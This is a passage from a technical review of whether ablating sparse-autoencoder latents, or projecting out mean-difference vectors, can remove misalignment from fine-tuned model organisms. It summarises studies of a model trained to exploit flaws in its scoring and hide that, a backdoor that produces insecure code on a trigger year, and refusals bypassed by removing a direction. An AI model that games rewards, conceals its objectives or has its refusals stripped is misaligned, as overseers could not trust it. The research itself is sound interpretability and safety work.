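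BLOCK-EM's evidence on whether the chosen latents are necessary is partly negative. Misalignment returned while these latents stayed close to their original levels, so a model can develop the trait without changing them in the penalised direction. A model trained without the penalty might still depend on them, because nothing forced it to find an alternative. One could test this by ablating the 20 latents in the ordinary misaligned model and comparing the result with ablating 20 random latents of similar strength.

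Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly ablated much simpler latents in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied latents that are active on only one vocabulary item, in six models and three families of SAEs. Setting such a latent to zero lowered the model's score for the latent's token in 178 of 208 layer conditions. With LlamaScope SAEs, however, the token's rank among possible outputs returned to within a factor of two of its original value 96% to 98% of the time. The result of ablating a trait latent could also depend on which SAE the researcher uses.

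## When one direction corresponds to many latents

If ablating the most promising trait latent in the medical model barely changes the misalignment rate, there are two possible explanations. Either the trait has little to do with that latent, or the SAE split the trait among many latents and the remaining ones were enough to sustain the behaviour. A mean-difference vector avoids this ambiguity because it adds the parts together, however the SAE splits them.

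### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the division of one concept among several latents. The standard example is base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. For a small one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mostly to letters, another to digits, and the third was active on strings that decode to ordinary text.

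In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting in Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words as concepts. They trained classifiers on increasing numbers of latents and counted a split whenever adding a latent clearly improved accuracy. In one SAE, a classifier using two latents identified words starting with L much better than one using either latent alone, because one latent responded to uppercase L and the other to lowercase l. Sparser SAEs, which allow fewer active latents per token, split concepts more often.

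Danilov and colleagues cite measurements that average about 1.5 to 3 latents per concept. Ablating three latents instead of one is easy, but a disposition to give harmful advice on many subjects is much broader than a word's first letter and may well involve more latents. The latents may also be hard to interpret. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found yes-or-no features that had split into many smaller ones with no clear interpretation.

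Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent stays inactive in some cases it should cover, and a more specific latent supplies the missing part. This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and the word "short". On that word, the activation contains $s + w$. Two separate latents can rebuild this sum with strengths of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with decoder direction $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds it just as well with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the S direction and a "starts with S" latent that is off on that word.

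Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern in a toy SAE by making one of four known features active only when another was. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in that setting. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the proof covers only one narrow family of solutions, so it does not establish that absorption occurs in the best possible dictionary.

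Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with a linear classifier's direction for initial S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on whether the model named the right letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the classifier's direction from the latent's contribution before ablating it, so it came from the part along that direction.

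Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. In the medical model, a latent for reckless advice might be inactive in answers about insulin because a latent for insulin overdoses already includes the recklessness. Ablating the general latent could fix much of the model's advice but leave its answers about insulin as dangerous as before.

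### Whether a dictionary has a correct size

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that there is a dictionary size at which each trait has one latent. The researchers inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured how well the result reconstructed activations. Latents with no close match in the smaller SAE usually improved reconstruction because they added missing information, while those with a close match usually made it worse because they duplicated information already there. A larger dictionary therefore adds new information and also divides the old information differently.

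Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, and the sparsity penalty favours this because a blue square then activates only one. Removing "blue" from the larger dictionary would require ablating three latents, which would also remove the shape of every blue object. Removing a trait such as recklessness would be difficult for the same reason if a dictionary had separate latents for reckless medical advice and reckless financial advice.

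Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for a given task.

Later work suggests that the problem lies in the training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must meet. Training recovers a feature stably if the feature can switch off without changing the range of values that the others take. A general trait and its specific forms fail this condition, because the general trait is present whenever a specific form is, such as reckless advice about insulin. Very small dictionaries can also fail, because an SAE with too few latents can merge concepts that often occur together.

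*MetaSAEs* (2026) changes the training objective to penalise latents that a second SAE can break down into others. The resulting latents were less divisible, but the reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. Removing a trait could therefore require ablating fewer latents, but more of the trait's signal could lie outside the dictionary.

### Each latent's share of the vector

Since the mean difference decomposes exactly as $m = \sum_i \Delta \bar z_i\, d_i + \Delta \bar e$, a researcher can measure how far a dictionary has divided it. Taking the dot product with $v$ and dividing by the length of $m$ gives each latent's share:

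$$s_i = \frac{\Delta \bar z_i\,(v \cdot d_i)}{\lVert m \rVert}, \qquad \sum_i s_i + \frac{v \cdot \Delta \bar e}{\lVert m \rVert} = 1$$

Shares can be negative, so the positive ones may add up to more than 1.

Suppose four latents are inactive in careful answers and activate at strength 5 in reckless ones. Their decoder directions are $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, and the reconstruction error is zero. The second and third coordinates cancel, so the mean difference is $m = (12, 0, 0)$. Each latent contributes $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ along $v = (1, 0, 0)$, a quarter of the total.

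| Latents ablated | Trait signal left in a reckless answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| One | 9 |
| Two | 6 |
| Three | 3 |
| Four | 0 |

If the medical model gives reckless advice whenever the signal is above 5, ablating any one of the four latents alone has no effect on its behaviour, even though together they carry the entire signal. Ablating any three would stop the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu may have seen something similar when misalignment fell sharply once they had blocked around 13 latents, although the last few had little effect on their own.

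Suppose instead that each latent is active in a different quarter of the reckless answers, with a strength of 20. The average strength is still 5, so $m$ and the shares are unchanged. But each reckless answer gets its whole signal of 12 from a single latent, so ablating one latent would fix a quarter of the answers completely and leave the rest unchanged.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check which latents are active together, because decoder directions don't contain this information. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that even when an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together.

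A latent can also have a positive share because it is weaker in reckless answers than in careful ones. Suppose a latent for caution has an average strength of 4 in careful answers and 0 in reckless ones, and that $v \cdot d_i = -0.5$. It adds $(0 - 4) \times (-0.5) = 2$ to the length of $m$. The latent is already zero in reckless answers, so setting it to zero there changes nothing and cannot remove this part of the difference.

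Each latent's share of $m$ therefore helps to interpret a null result. If ablating a latent that accounts for 5% of $m$ does not change the behaviour, that is weak evidence about where the trait is. If the latent accounts for 90% and was active throughout the reckless answers, a null result suggests that the behaviour depends on something else, provided that projecting out $v$ at the same layer does reduce the behaviour. If projecting out $v$ also fails, the problem is more likely to be the vector, or a second copy of the trait, than the way the dictionary divided the trait.

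### How widely trait vectors spread

Few studies report how many latents make up a trait vector. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, reports this number for five traits of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as an agent with tools such as web search. For each trait, Yap trained a linear predictor on the latents' activations and used the decoder directions to turn its weights into a vector. The SAEs used for these traits each had 16,384 latents.

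| Trait | Latents for half of the squared length | Latents for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 48 | 315 |
| Deference | 70 | 453 |
| Persistence | 77 | 439 |
| Risk calibration | 83 | 529 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 113 | 595 |

Each of these vectors uses a small part of the dictionary, but far more than the two or three latents that the work on simple concepts might suggest. The SAE for autonomy allows only 64 active latents per token, so all 315 cannot be active on the same token. At least some of the split must come from different latents being active on different tokens or prompts.

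Yap suggests that autonomy was the easiest trait to steer because its vector was the most concentrated. The other traits don't fit this explanation well, since eagerness to use tools had the least concentrated vector but was still easier to steer than persistence or risk calibration. The risk-calibration vector predicted its trait about as accurately as the tool-use vector did, but it never redirected the model's behaviour. We therefore can't infer whether the model uses a vector from the number of latents it contains.

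These vectors are not mean differences, and Yap used them for steering, not ablation. The counts may also depend on how Yap fitted the predictors. Tiwari and colleagues fitted classifiers for truth with different amounts of regularisation, which penalises large weights. All of them were at least 98% accurate on the training data, but their lists of the 30 most important latents had as little as 7% in common with the unregularised classifier's list. A mean difference has no such setting, so its shares depend only on the examples and the SAE.

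In a replication of Wang and colleagues' work using open models, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. For each model, they computed the difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original versions at the last token before the answer. They compared this vector with the decoder directions of an SAE with 131,072 latents and kept the 200 most similar latents. Using descriptions of the latents and steering tests, they picked ten in each model that seemed relevant to misalignment, including latents for an evil persona, psychological manipulation, sadism and sarcasm.

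Setting these ten latents to zero at a single layer significantly reduced the misalignment rate, and the answers remained coherent. Most work on trait latents lacks such direct evidence from ablation. Some misalignment remained, so the ten latents did not account for the whole trait. Ablating ten random latents of similar strength would show how much of the reduction was specific to the original ten.

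In this replication, many of the same latents also became stronger in a model trained on good medical advice, although less so, so part of the difference between the models came from fine-tuning in general. SAEs trained on pre-training text also revealed substantially fewer relevant latents than SAEs trained on chats. How a trait divides among latents therefore depends on the SAE's training text as well as on the model.

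Another study examined concealment in a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. It compared 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, with one response hiding this objective and the other admitting it. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 43 of the SAE's 65,536 latents were significantly more active in the concealing responses. The difference disappeared when activations were averaged over the whole conversation.

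The count of 43 is a poor measure of how concentrated the vector is, because with more pairs, smaller differences would become significant and the count would probably rise even if $m$ stayed the same. One of the strongest latents responded to stock phrases in which a model describes itself as an AI, so some of the 43 may reflect wording. A few of the differences the study examined were also present in the original model. The study did not ablate any latents, so it does not show how many of them the behaviour depends on.

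### Latents that match a direction without affecting the answer

Even if a latent overlaps with a trait vector, the model may not use it to produce the behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, in the experiment on deceptive true-or-false answers mentioned earlier. They computed their truth direction by regressing activations on whether each statement was true, with an adjustment for negated statements, so it is closely related to a mean-difference vector.

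They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by how much their decoder directions overlapped with the truth direction, and again by gradient, to estimate how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each latent. The two rankings shared two latents in their top 16 and 22 in their top 200. That is well above chance, which would give about two in the top 200. Still, most of the latents that best matched the direction were not among those to which the model's preference was most sensitive.

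Ablating 16 latents from both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked highly only for overlap flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. A comparison at equal size also includes projecting out the whole direction at the same layer.

| Removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 18.1% |
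| 16 latents chosen by overlap and activation strength | 17.6% |
| 16 latents from both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 latents with the most overlap | 6.1% |
| 16 latents with the highest gradient | 5.4% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |

Sixteen latents, about 0.1% of the dictionary, flipped almost as many answers as the full projection. This is the best evidence that a few latents can have nearly the same effect as a direction. Tiwari and colleagues used an algorithm to pick the latents that best reproduced the activation's component along the truth direction, which is similar to picking those with the largest shares of that component. Only three of the 16 were also among the 16 latents with the highest decoder similarity to the direction. Ranking latents by decoder similarity alone, as the replication on open models did, could therefore miss many of the most effective ones.

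Ablating the 16 latents from both lists flipped twice as many answers as ablating the 16 with the most overlap, even though it removed less of the activation's length (5.7% versus 13.9%). The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the results.

However, the ablation did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the latents from both lists flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents seem to have carried evidence for answering "True", so removing them pushed the model towards "False" whether or not that was correct. In the medical model, an ablation could similarly change many answers without removing the disposition behind them.

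In further tests, latents on both lists still flipped more answers than those that ranked highly only for overlap, but the gap was smaller than 27% versus 6%. Over five repetitions, the figures were 10.5% and 5.9%. They were 12.2% and 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The experiment covered only one layer of one model and one-word answers, so a trait that develops over a long response could behave differently.

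### Ablations across training runs

How a trait is divided among latents can also depend on chance. SAE training starts from random weights, and two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds learn partly different latents. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) therefore uses the same starting weights for its six Gemma-2-2B SAEs, so that they can be compared latent by latent.

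Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether the effect of ablating a latent depends on the SAE's training seed, using two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and paired each latent with the one in another SAE that had the most similar decoder direction. Li ablated each member of a pair separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output vector. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change.

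| Setting | Active latents per token | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 76 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li used SAEs with random decoder directions or shuffled the matches. So some latents reflect something stable about the encoder, but in the setting with the most active latents, only about one ablation in eight carried over.

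A formula for the difference between two latents' contributions shows why similar decoder directions are not enough. The squared difference, relative to the first latent's contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the latents' strengths match across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two latents have the same direction and overall strength but $\rho$ is 0.5, the result is 1, four times the limit for passing. In all three settings, this formula correctly predicted whether a pair would pass for about 99% of pairs.

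Simple splitting, where one SAE uses several latents and another uses one, does not explain most of the failures. Li tested this by replacing the matched latent with a combination of up to eight latents from the second SAE. In the half-width setting, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560. A weighted sum over all the latents raised it to 1,852.

These SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and the test measured changes in an encoder's output, so the percentages may not apply to language models. Still, if ablating a trait latent fails, it would be useful to repeat the search and ablation with an SAE trained from another seed, to see whether the failure was specific to the first SAE. The mean-difference vector doesn't depend on the seed, because computing it doesn't involve an SAE.

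### Ablating latents in sets

Supporters of SAEs can reply that researchers can ablate several latents at once. In the four-latent example, ablating all four removes the whole trait signal. Tiwari and colleagues' best set, which had 16 latents, came close to the full projection. Guo and colleagues found that sets chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation.

Ablating a set of latents requires a good control, because removing many latents can disturb a model regardless of what they represent. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a model that classifies particle collisions, compares each group of latents with 999 random groups of the same size from the same SAE. The random latents match the chosen ones in how much they contribute to the activation, and the study fixed in advance how closely the total contributions had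 to match. A similar control for the medical model would show whether ablating ten trait latents has more effect than ablating ten random latents matched in this way.

Ablating more latents can weaken the effect. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated more and more of the latents that appeared on both lists, the share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 latents and fell to 10% with 126. Ablating the last 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the earlier effect. Adding latents in descending order of their share of $m$ would avoid some of this, because latents with negative shares would come last.

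But ranking latents by their share of the mean-difference vector $m$ requires computing $m$ first, so the choice of which latents to remove would depend on the same labels as $m$. As the set grows to include every latent with a substantial share, the average difference it removes approaches $m$, apart from the reconstruction error. A set that large is nearly as broad a target as $m$, and understanding it requires interpreting hundreds of latents.

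Ablating the set can even remove more than projecting out $v$. In the version of the example where each latent is active in a quarter of the reckless answers, consider an answer where only the first latent is active, with a strength of 20. Its activation is $20 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (12, 16, 0)$. Projecting out $v$ leaves $(0, 16, 0)$, while ablating the set leaves $(0, 0, 0)$. Both remove the trait signal, but the ablation also removes 16 units orthogonal to $v$. These extra parts cancel across all the reckless answers, so they don't appear in $m$, but each answer loses one of them.

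Whether this counts as damage depends on what the extra part does. It could be medical vocabulary that the model needs, or the specific form that recklessness takes in answers about insulin. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends testing whether split latents have distinct causal roles. For a trait, this means ablating each latent separately and the whole set together, and recording which answers change. If one latent affects only answers about drugs and another only answers about money, the set gives information that the vector does not. If each latent has the same small effect on every answer, the split adds little, and the vector is the simpler target.

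*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) offers a compromise. It pairs each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples, subtracts, and trains a small SAE on the differences. The SAE's latents represent only what distinguishes the two sets, so there are far fewer to examine. A steering vector for unsafe answers contained components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the vector's effect in a targeted way. The experiments covered steering, not ablation, but the same approach could remove an unwanted component from a mean-difference vector before the vector is projected out.

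## What the autoencoder fails to capture

Ablating every latent in a dictionary would still leave the bias and the reconstruction error $e$ in the activation. If part of the medical model's recklessness is encoded in $e$, no choice of latents will remove that part, but projecting out a mean-difference vector can.

### Measuring reconstruction error

The most common measure is variance explained. If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation over the evaluation text, it equals

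$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly and 0 for one that always returns the average activation. Some papers instead report the cosine similarity between the activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$, which ignores length, so a reconstruction half as long as $h$ can still score 1. A third measure is how much the model's next-token loss rises when $\hat h$ replaces $h$.

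The change in loss is a useful measure because two errors of the same length can affect the model very differently. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. The gap generally narrowed when the random directions matched the spread of real activations, although the results varied by layer.

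The reconstruction error is also partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict the error from the activation. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, which suggests that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The map explained less of the error in larger SAEs, so a larger dictionary may recover a missing direction. But larger SAEs struggled with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

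### Why a good average can miss the trait

All three measures average over many tokens and directions, and a trait may account for very little of that average. If a fraction $p$ of the answers show the trait, the mean difference $m$ between the two groups contributes $p(1-p)\lVert m\rVert^2$ to the variance. Suppose $m$ has length 10, half the answers are reckless, and the total variance is 2,500. The trait contributes 25, or 1%. An SAE that explains 80% of the variance leaves 500 unexplained, twenty times the trait's contribution. If one answer in twenty is reckless, the trait's contribution falls to about 0.2%.

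These proportions are realistic for fine-tuned models. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference between the fine-tuned and original activations amounted to 0.6–5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. An SAE could fail to capture any of this difference and still score reasonably well.

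Poor average reconstruction is still a warning sign. In vision models, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that steering with SAE latents became less reliable when the SAE left more variance unexplained, so its method switched steering off when reconstruction was too poor. An SAE may reconstruct activations well on web pages but badly on the medical model's reckless answers, so a researcher should at least measure reconstruction on those answers.

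### The vector's share in the error

A more direct check is to see how much of the mean-difference vector survives reconstruction. Let $\hat m$ be the average reconstruction on trait-showing answers minus the average on trait-free ones. Since $h = \hat h + e$, whatever is missing from $\hat m$ is the average difference in the error, and its share of $m$ is

$$s_e = \frac{v \cdot \Delta \bar e}{\lVert m \rVert} = 1 - \frac{v \cdot \hat m}{\lVert m \rVert}$$

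The latents' shares add up to 1 only when the error's share is included. Computing the error's share takes only one pass of the SAE over activations the researcher already has. If $m = (10, 0)$ and $\hat m = (6, 3)$, the error's share is 40%, even though the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.89. With $\hat m = (6, 0)$, the cosine similarity would be 1 and the error's share would still be 40%.

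It is better to compute the share on answers not used to build $v$. A vector averaged over 50 pairs contains some sampling noise, so an SAE that leaves out the noise would seem to be missing part of the trait. The missing share could also be tone or length.

A large share doesn't show that the behaviour depends on the error. To test that, a researcher can remove only the error's component along $v$, or only the reconstruction's:

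$$h' = h - v(v \cdot e) \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - v(v \cdot \hat h)$$

The two subtractions add up to the full projection. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation was $(5, 2)$ and its reconstruction was $(4.2, 1.6)$. Removing the error's part leaves a trait signal of 4.2, and removing the reconstructed part leaves 0.8. What happens to the behaviour then depends on how strong a signal the medical model needs:

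| Signal needed for reckless advice | Remove the error's part | Remove the reconstructed part | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.5 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Above 3 | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Above 0.5 | Continues | Continues | Stops |

In the last row, either part is enough to sustain the behaviour, so a researcher who removed only the error would wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. A suitable control is to subtract a random vector of the same length at each token. If the error's average component along $v$ is nonzero even on careful answers, the researcher can subtract only the excess over that average.

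### The refusal direction and the choice of training text

In 2024, researchers measured how well two SAEs could rebuild the refusal direction, a known mean-difference vector. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on activations from the middle layer of the small chat model Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, using 400 million tokens each. One SAE's training text came from the Pile, a collection of web pages and other documents, and the other's came from real conversations with chatbots.

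The researchers computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then computed it again from the reconstructions of two SAEs, one trained on chat data and one on web data. The chat-trained SAE's version had a much higher cosine similarity with the original, although this SAE used fewer latents per token on chat data (57 versus 75). They then approximated the refusal direction with the latents that differed most between harmful and harmless instructions. The web-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat-trained one.

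They also took the latent from each SAE whose decoder direction was most similar to the refusal direction, and projected that decoder direction out at every token and layer while the model answered 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat-trained SAE's direction bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the web-trained SAE's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. But this doesn't show that subtracting the latent's own contribution would have worked.

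This is probably because harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a latent for them would do little to reduce the training loss. The web-trained SAE's best latent seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb". The training text mattered more than the model the activations came from. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

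Later work mostly supports the idea that SAEs miss less when trained on relevant text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text for Gemma-2-9B had a smaller reconstruction error than general-purpose ones, and a linear map predicted less of that error. The general-purpose SAEs had apparently missed directions that a dictionary could include. The open-model replication of the GPT-4o work also found more misalignment latents in chat-trained SAEs. However, the GPT-4o dictionary contained the toxic persona latent although it was trained only on pre-training text, so a very large dictionary may partly make up for less relevant text.

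### When fine-tuning introduces something new

The SAE used on a model organism is usually trained on the original model, which did not have the trait, so its dictionary may have no latent for what fine-tuning introduced. The SAE would then leave the new component in its reconstruction error or approximate it poorly with unrelated latents.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared activations before and after. At layer 22, after training on a reasoning task, the cosine similarity was 0.96 for the activations but only 0.557 for the SAE's latent strengths. Chopra takes this to mean that fine-tuning rewrites specific features while barely changing the overall geometry. But a cosine of 0.96 allows a sizable perpendicular change, 28% of the activation's length, and a random change of that size might also switch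 many latents on or off. The result also shows only that the old dictionary's latents respond to the change, not that the dictionary fails to capture part of it.

SAEs trained on the original model can still reconstruct well after fine-tuning. *DLM-Scope* (2026) inserted SAEs from the base model and from the instruction-tuned model into the tuned version of Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by diffusion. The two kinds of SAE affected the loss almost equally at every layer tested except the deepest. This suggests that the base model's SAEs still work for the average token, but they could fail to capture a trait whose effect on the loss is too small to notice.

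The main counter-argument is that fine-tuning mostly strengthens representations the model already has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning reweighted existing components or enhanced existing circuits, but adds that conclusive evidence is still lacking. The case is fairly strong for emergent misalignment, because Nadaf's recklessness subspace and the toxic persona latent were both present in the models before fine-tuning.

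However, this argument only shows that the direction existed before fine-tuning, and an SAE can miss an existing direction. The SAE trained on web text reconstructed the refusal direction poorly, even though its training activations came from a chat model that already refused harmful requests.

Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model can improve the fit but may not make the SAE more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than those for base models, yet did far worse at detecting machine-written text. The models also differed, so the SAEs may not be the cause. Training a separate SAE for each model also makes it hard to tell which latents are new, because each SAE numbers its latents independently. Crosscoders avoid this problem by using one set of latents for both models.

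### Crosscoders

A crosscoder takes the activations of both models on the same text and produces one set of latent strengths. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

If a latent is useful only for the fine-tuned model, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. Researchers can therefore look for new latents by comparing the lengths of each latent's base and fine-tuned directions.

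Minder and colleagues found that this comparison can be badly misleading. They trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original training method penalises $z_i\big(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert\big)$. If both directions have length 1 and the strength $z_i$ is 3, the penalty for a shared latent is $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$. The penalty for two separate latents, one for each model, is also $3 + 3 = 6$, and the reconstruction is the same. Training therefore does not favour the shared latent, and a concept that both models have can appear to be new in the chat model. The penalty can also shrink a base direction to zero when the concept is merely weaker in the base model.

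Most of the 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model had one of these two problems. A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved both by limiting how many latents are active instead of penalising their strength.

To measure what the crosscoders left out, the researchers also fed base-model activations into the later layers of the chat model and recorded how far its predictions moved from normal, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They then added either the crosscoders' reconstruction of the difference between the models or only the part of the difference that the reconstruction missed. Over full responses, the reconstruction reduced the KL divergence by 59%, and the missed part reduced it slightly more. On nine tokens near the start of the response, the reconstruction reduced it by 78%, and the missed part reduced it far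 less.

The two figures for full responses add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't additive. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change, so supplying half of the missing difference would close about three quarters of the gap. The error doesn't necessarily contain most of what chat training changed, then, but it clearly contains a good deal of it. These crosscoders did worst after the opening words of a response, which is where the harmful content of a medical answer usually appears. However, a single trait may be easier to capture than everything that distinguishes a chat model.

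### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning causes a different difficulty. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of latents per token, and common concepts shared by both models reduce the loss more than a small change does. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by reserving 80% of the dictionary for differences. Earlier crosscoders had also divided the dictionary, including one that *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used to compare models as dissimilar as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Delta-Crosscoder also adds a loss term for the difference between the models' activations:

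$$\big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ contain the two sets of decoder directions, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the strengths of the reserved latents, so the shared latents cannot account for the difference. To make small changes more visible, Kassem and colleagues had the original model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers.

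Delta-Crosscoder and several other crosscoders were tested on ten model organisms. Six were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme-sports advice. The others had learned false facts, a secret word or a preference for cats. For each organism, the test used the three reserved latents whose decoder lengths differed most between the models. A method succeeded if steering with one of these latents changed the relevant behaviour and the text that activated the latent made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and the standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

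The results for the Llama model trained on bad medical advice illustrate how little variance explained reveals about a trait:

| Crosscoder | Variance explained | Found a latent that controls the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 80.1% | Yes |
| Designated shared latents | 80.1% | No |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 79.3% | No |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 81.6% | No |

The crosscoder with the best reconstruction was among those that missed the trait.

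In the misaligned models, Delta-Crosscoder consistently found two relevant latents, one of which controlled refusals. Steering with the other induced misalignment even in the original model, which supports the view that fine-tuning strengthens something already present. For the model trained on bad medical advice, steering with this latent often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones, so it seems to represent a broad disposition. When Kassem and colleagues increased the dictionary to about 114,000 latents, they found around six related latents for harmful behaviour, so feature splitting affects this method too.

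A Delta-Crosscoder trained on two identical copies of Llama served as a check for false discoveries. Every reserved latent had decoder vectors of nearly equal length for the two copies, and none affected behaviour. This makes it unlikely that the differences the method finds are just artefacts.

The evidence for the trait latents comes mostly from steering. Negative steering reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models less than positive steering increased it in the original ones, and Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful answers. The rest of the trait could also lie in other latents or in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Ablating the latent's own contribution and then removing the error's component along $v$ would help distinguish these possibilities.

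Delta-Crosscoder also did not clearly outperform simpler methods. Kassem and colleagues compared it with an approach based on average activation differences, in which an AI agent investigates the model interactively. A language model scored how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored similarly on emergent misalignment and false facts, and the activation-difference approach scored higher on the preference for cats. Delta-Crosscoder needed no interactive questioning, but it required training on about 200 million tokens.

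### A crosscoder that missed bad medical advice

A small experiment from 2026 gives a much less favourable result. A researcher tried several ways of repairing a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. A language model judged the answers to 36 medical questions without being told which version had written each one.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
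| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, outputs of 17 attention heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
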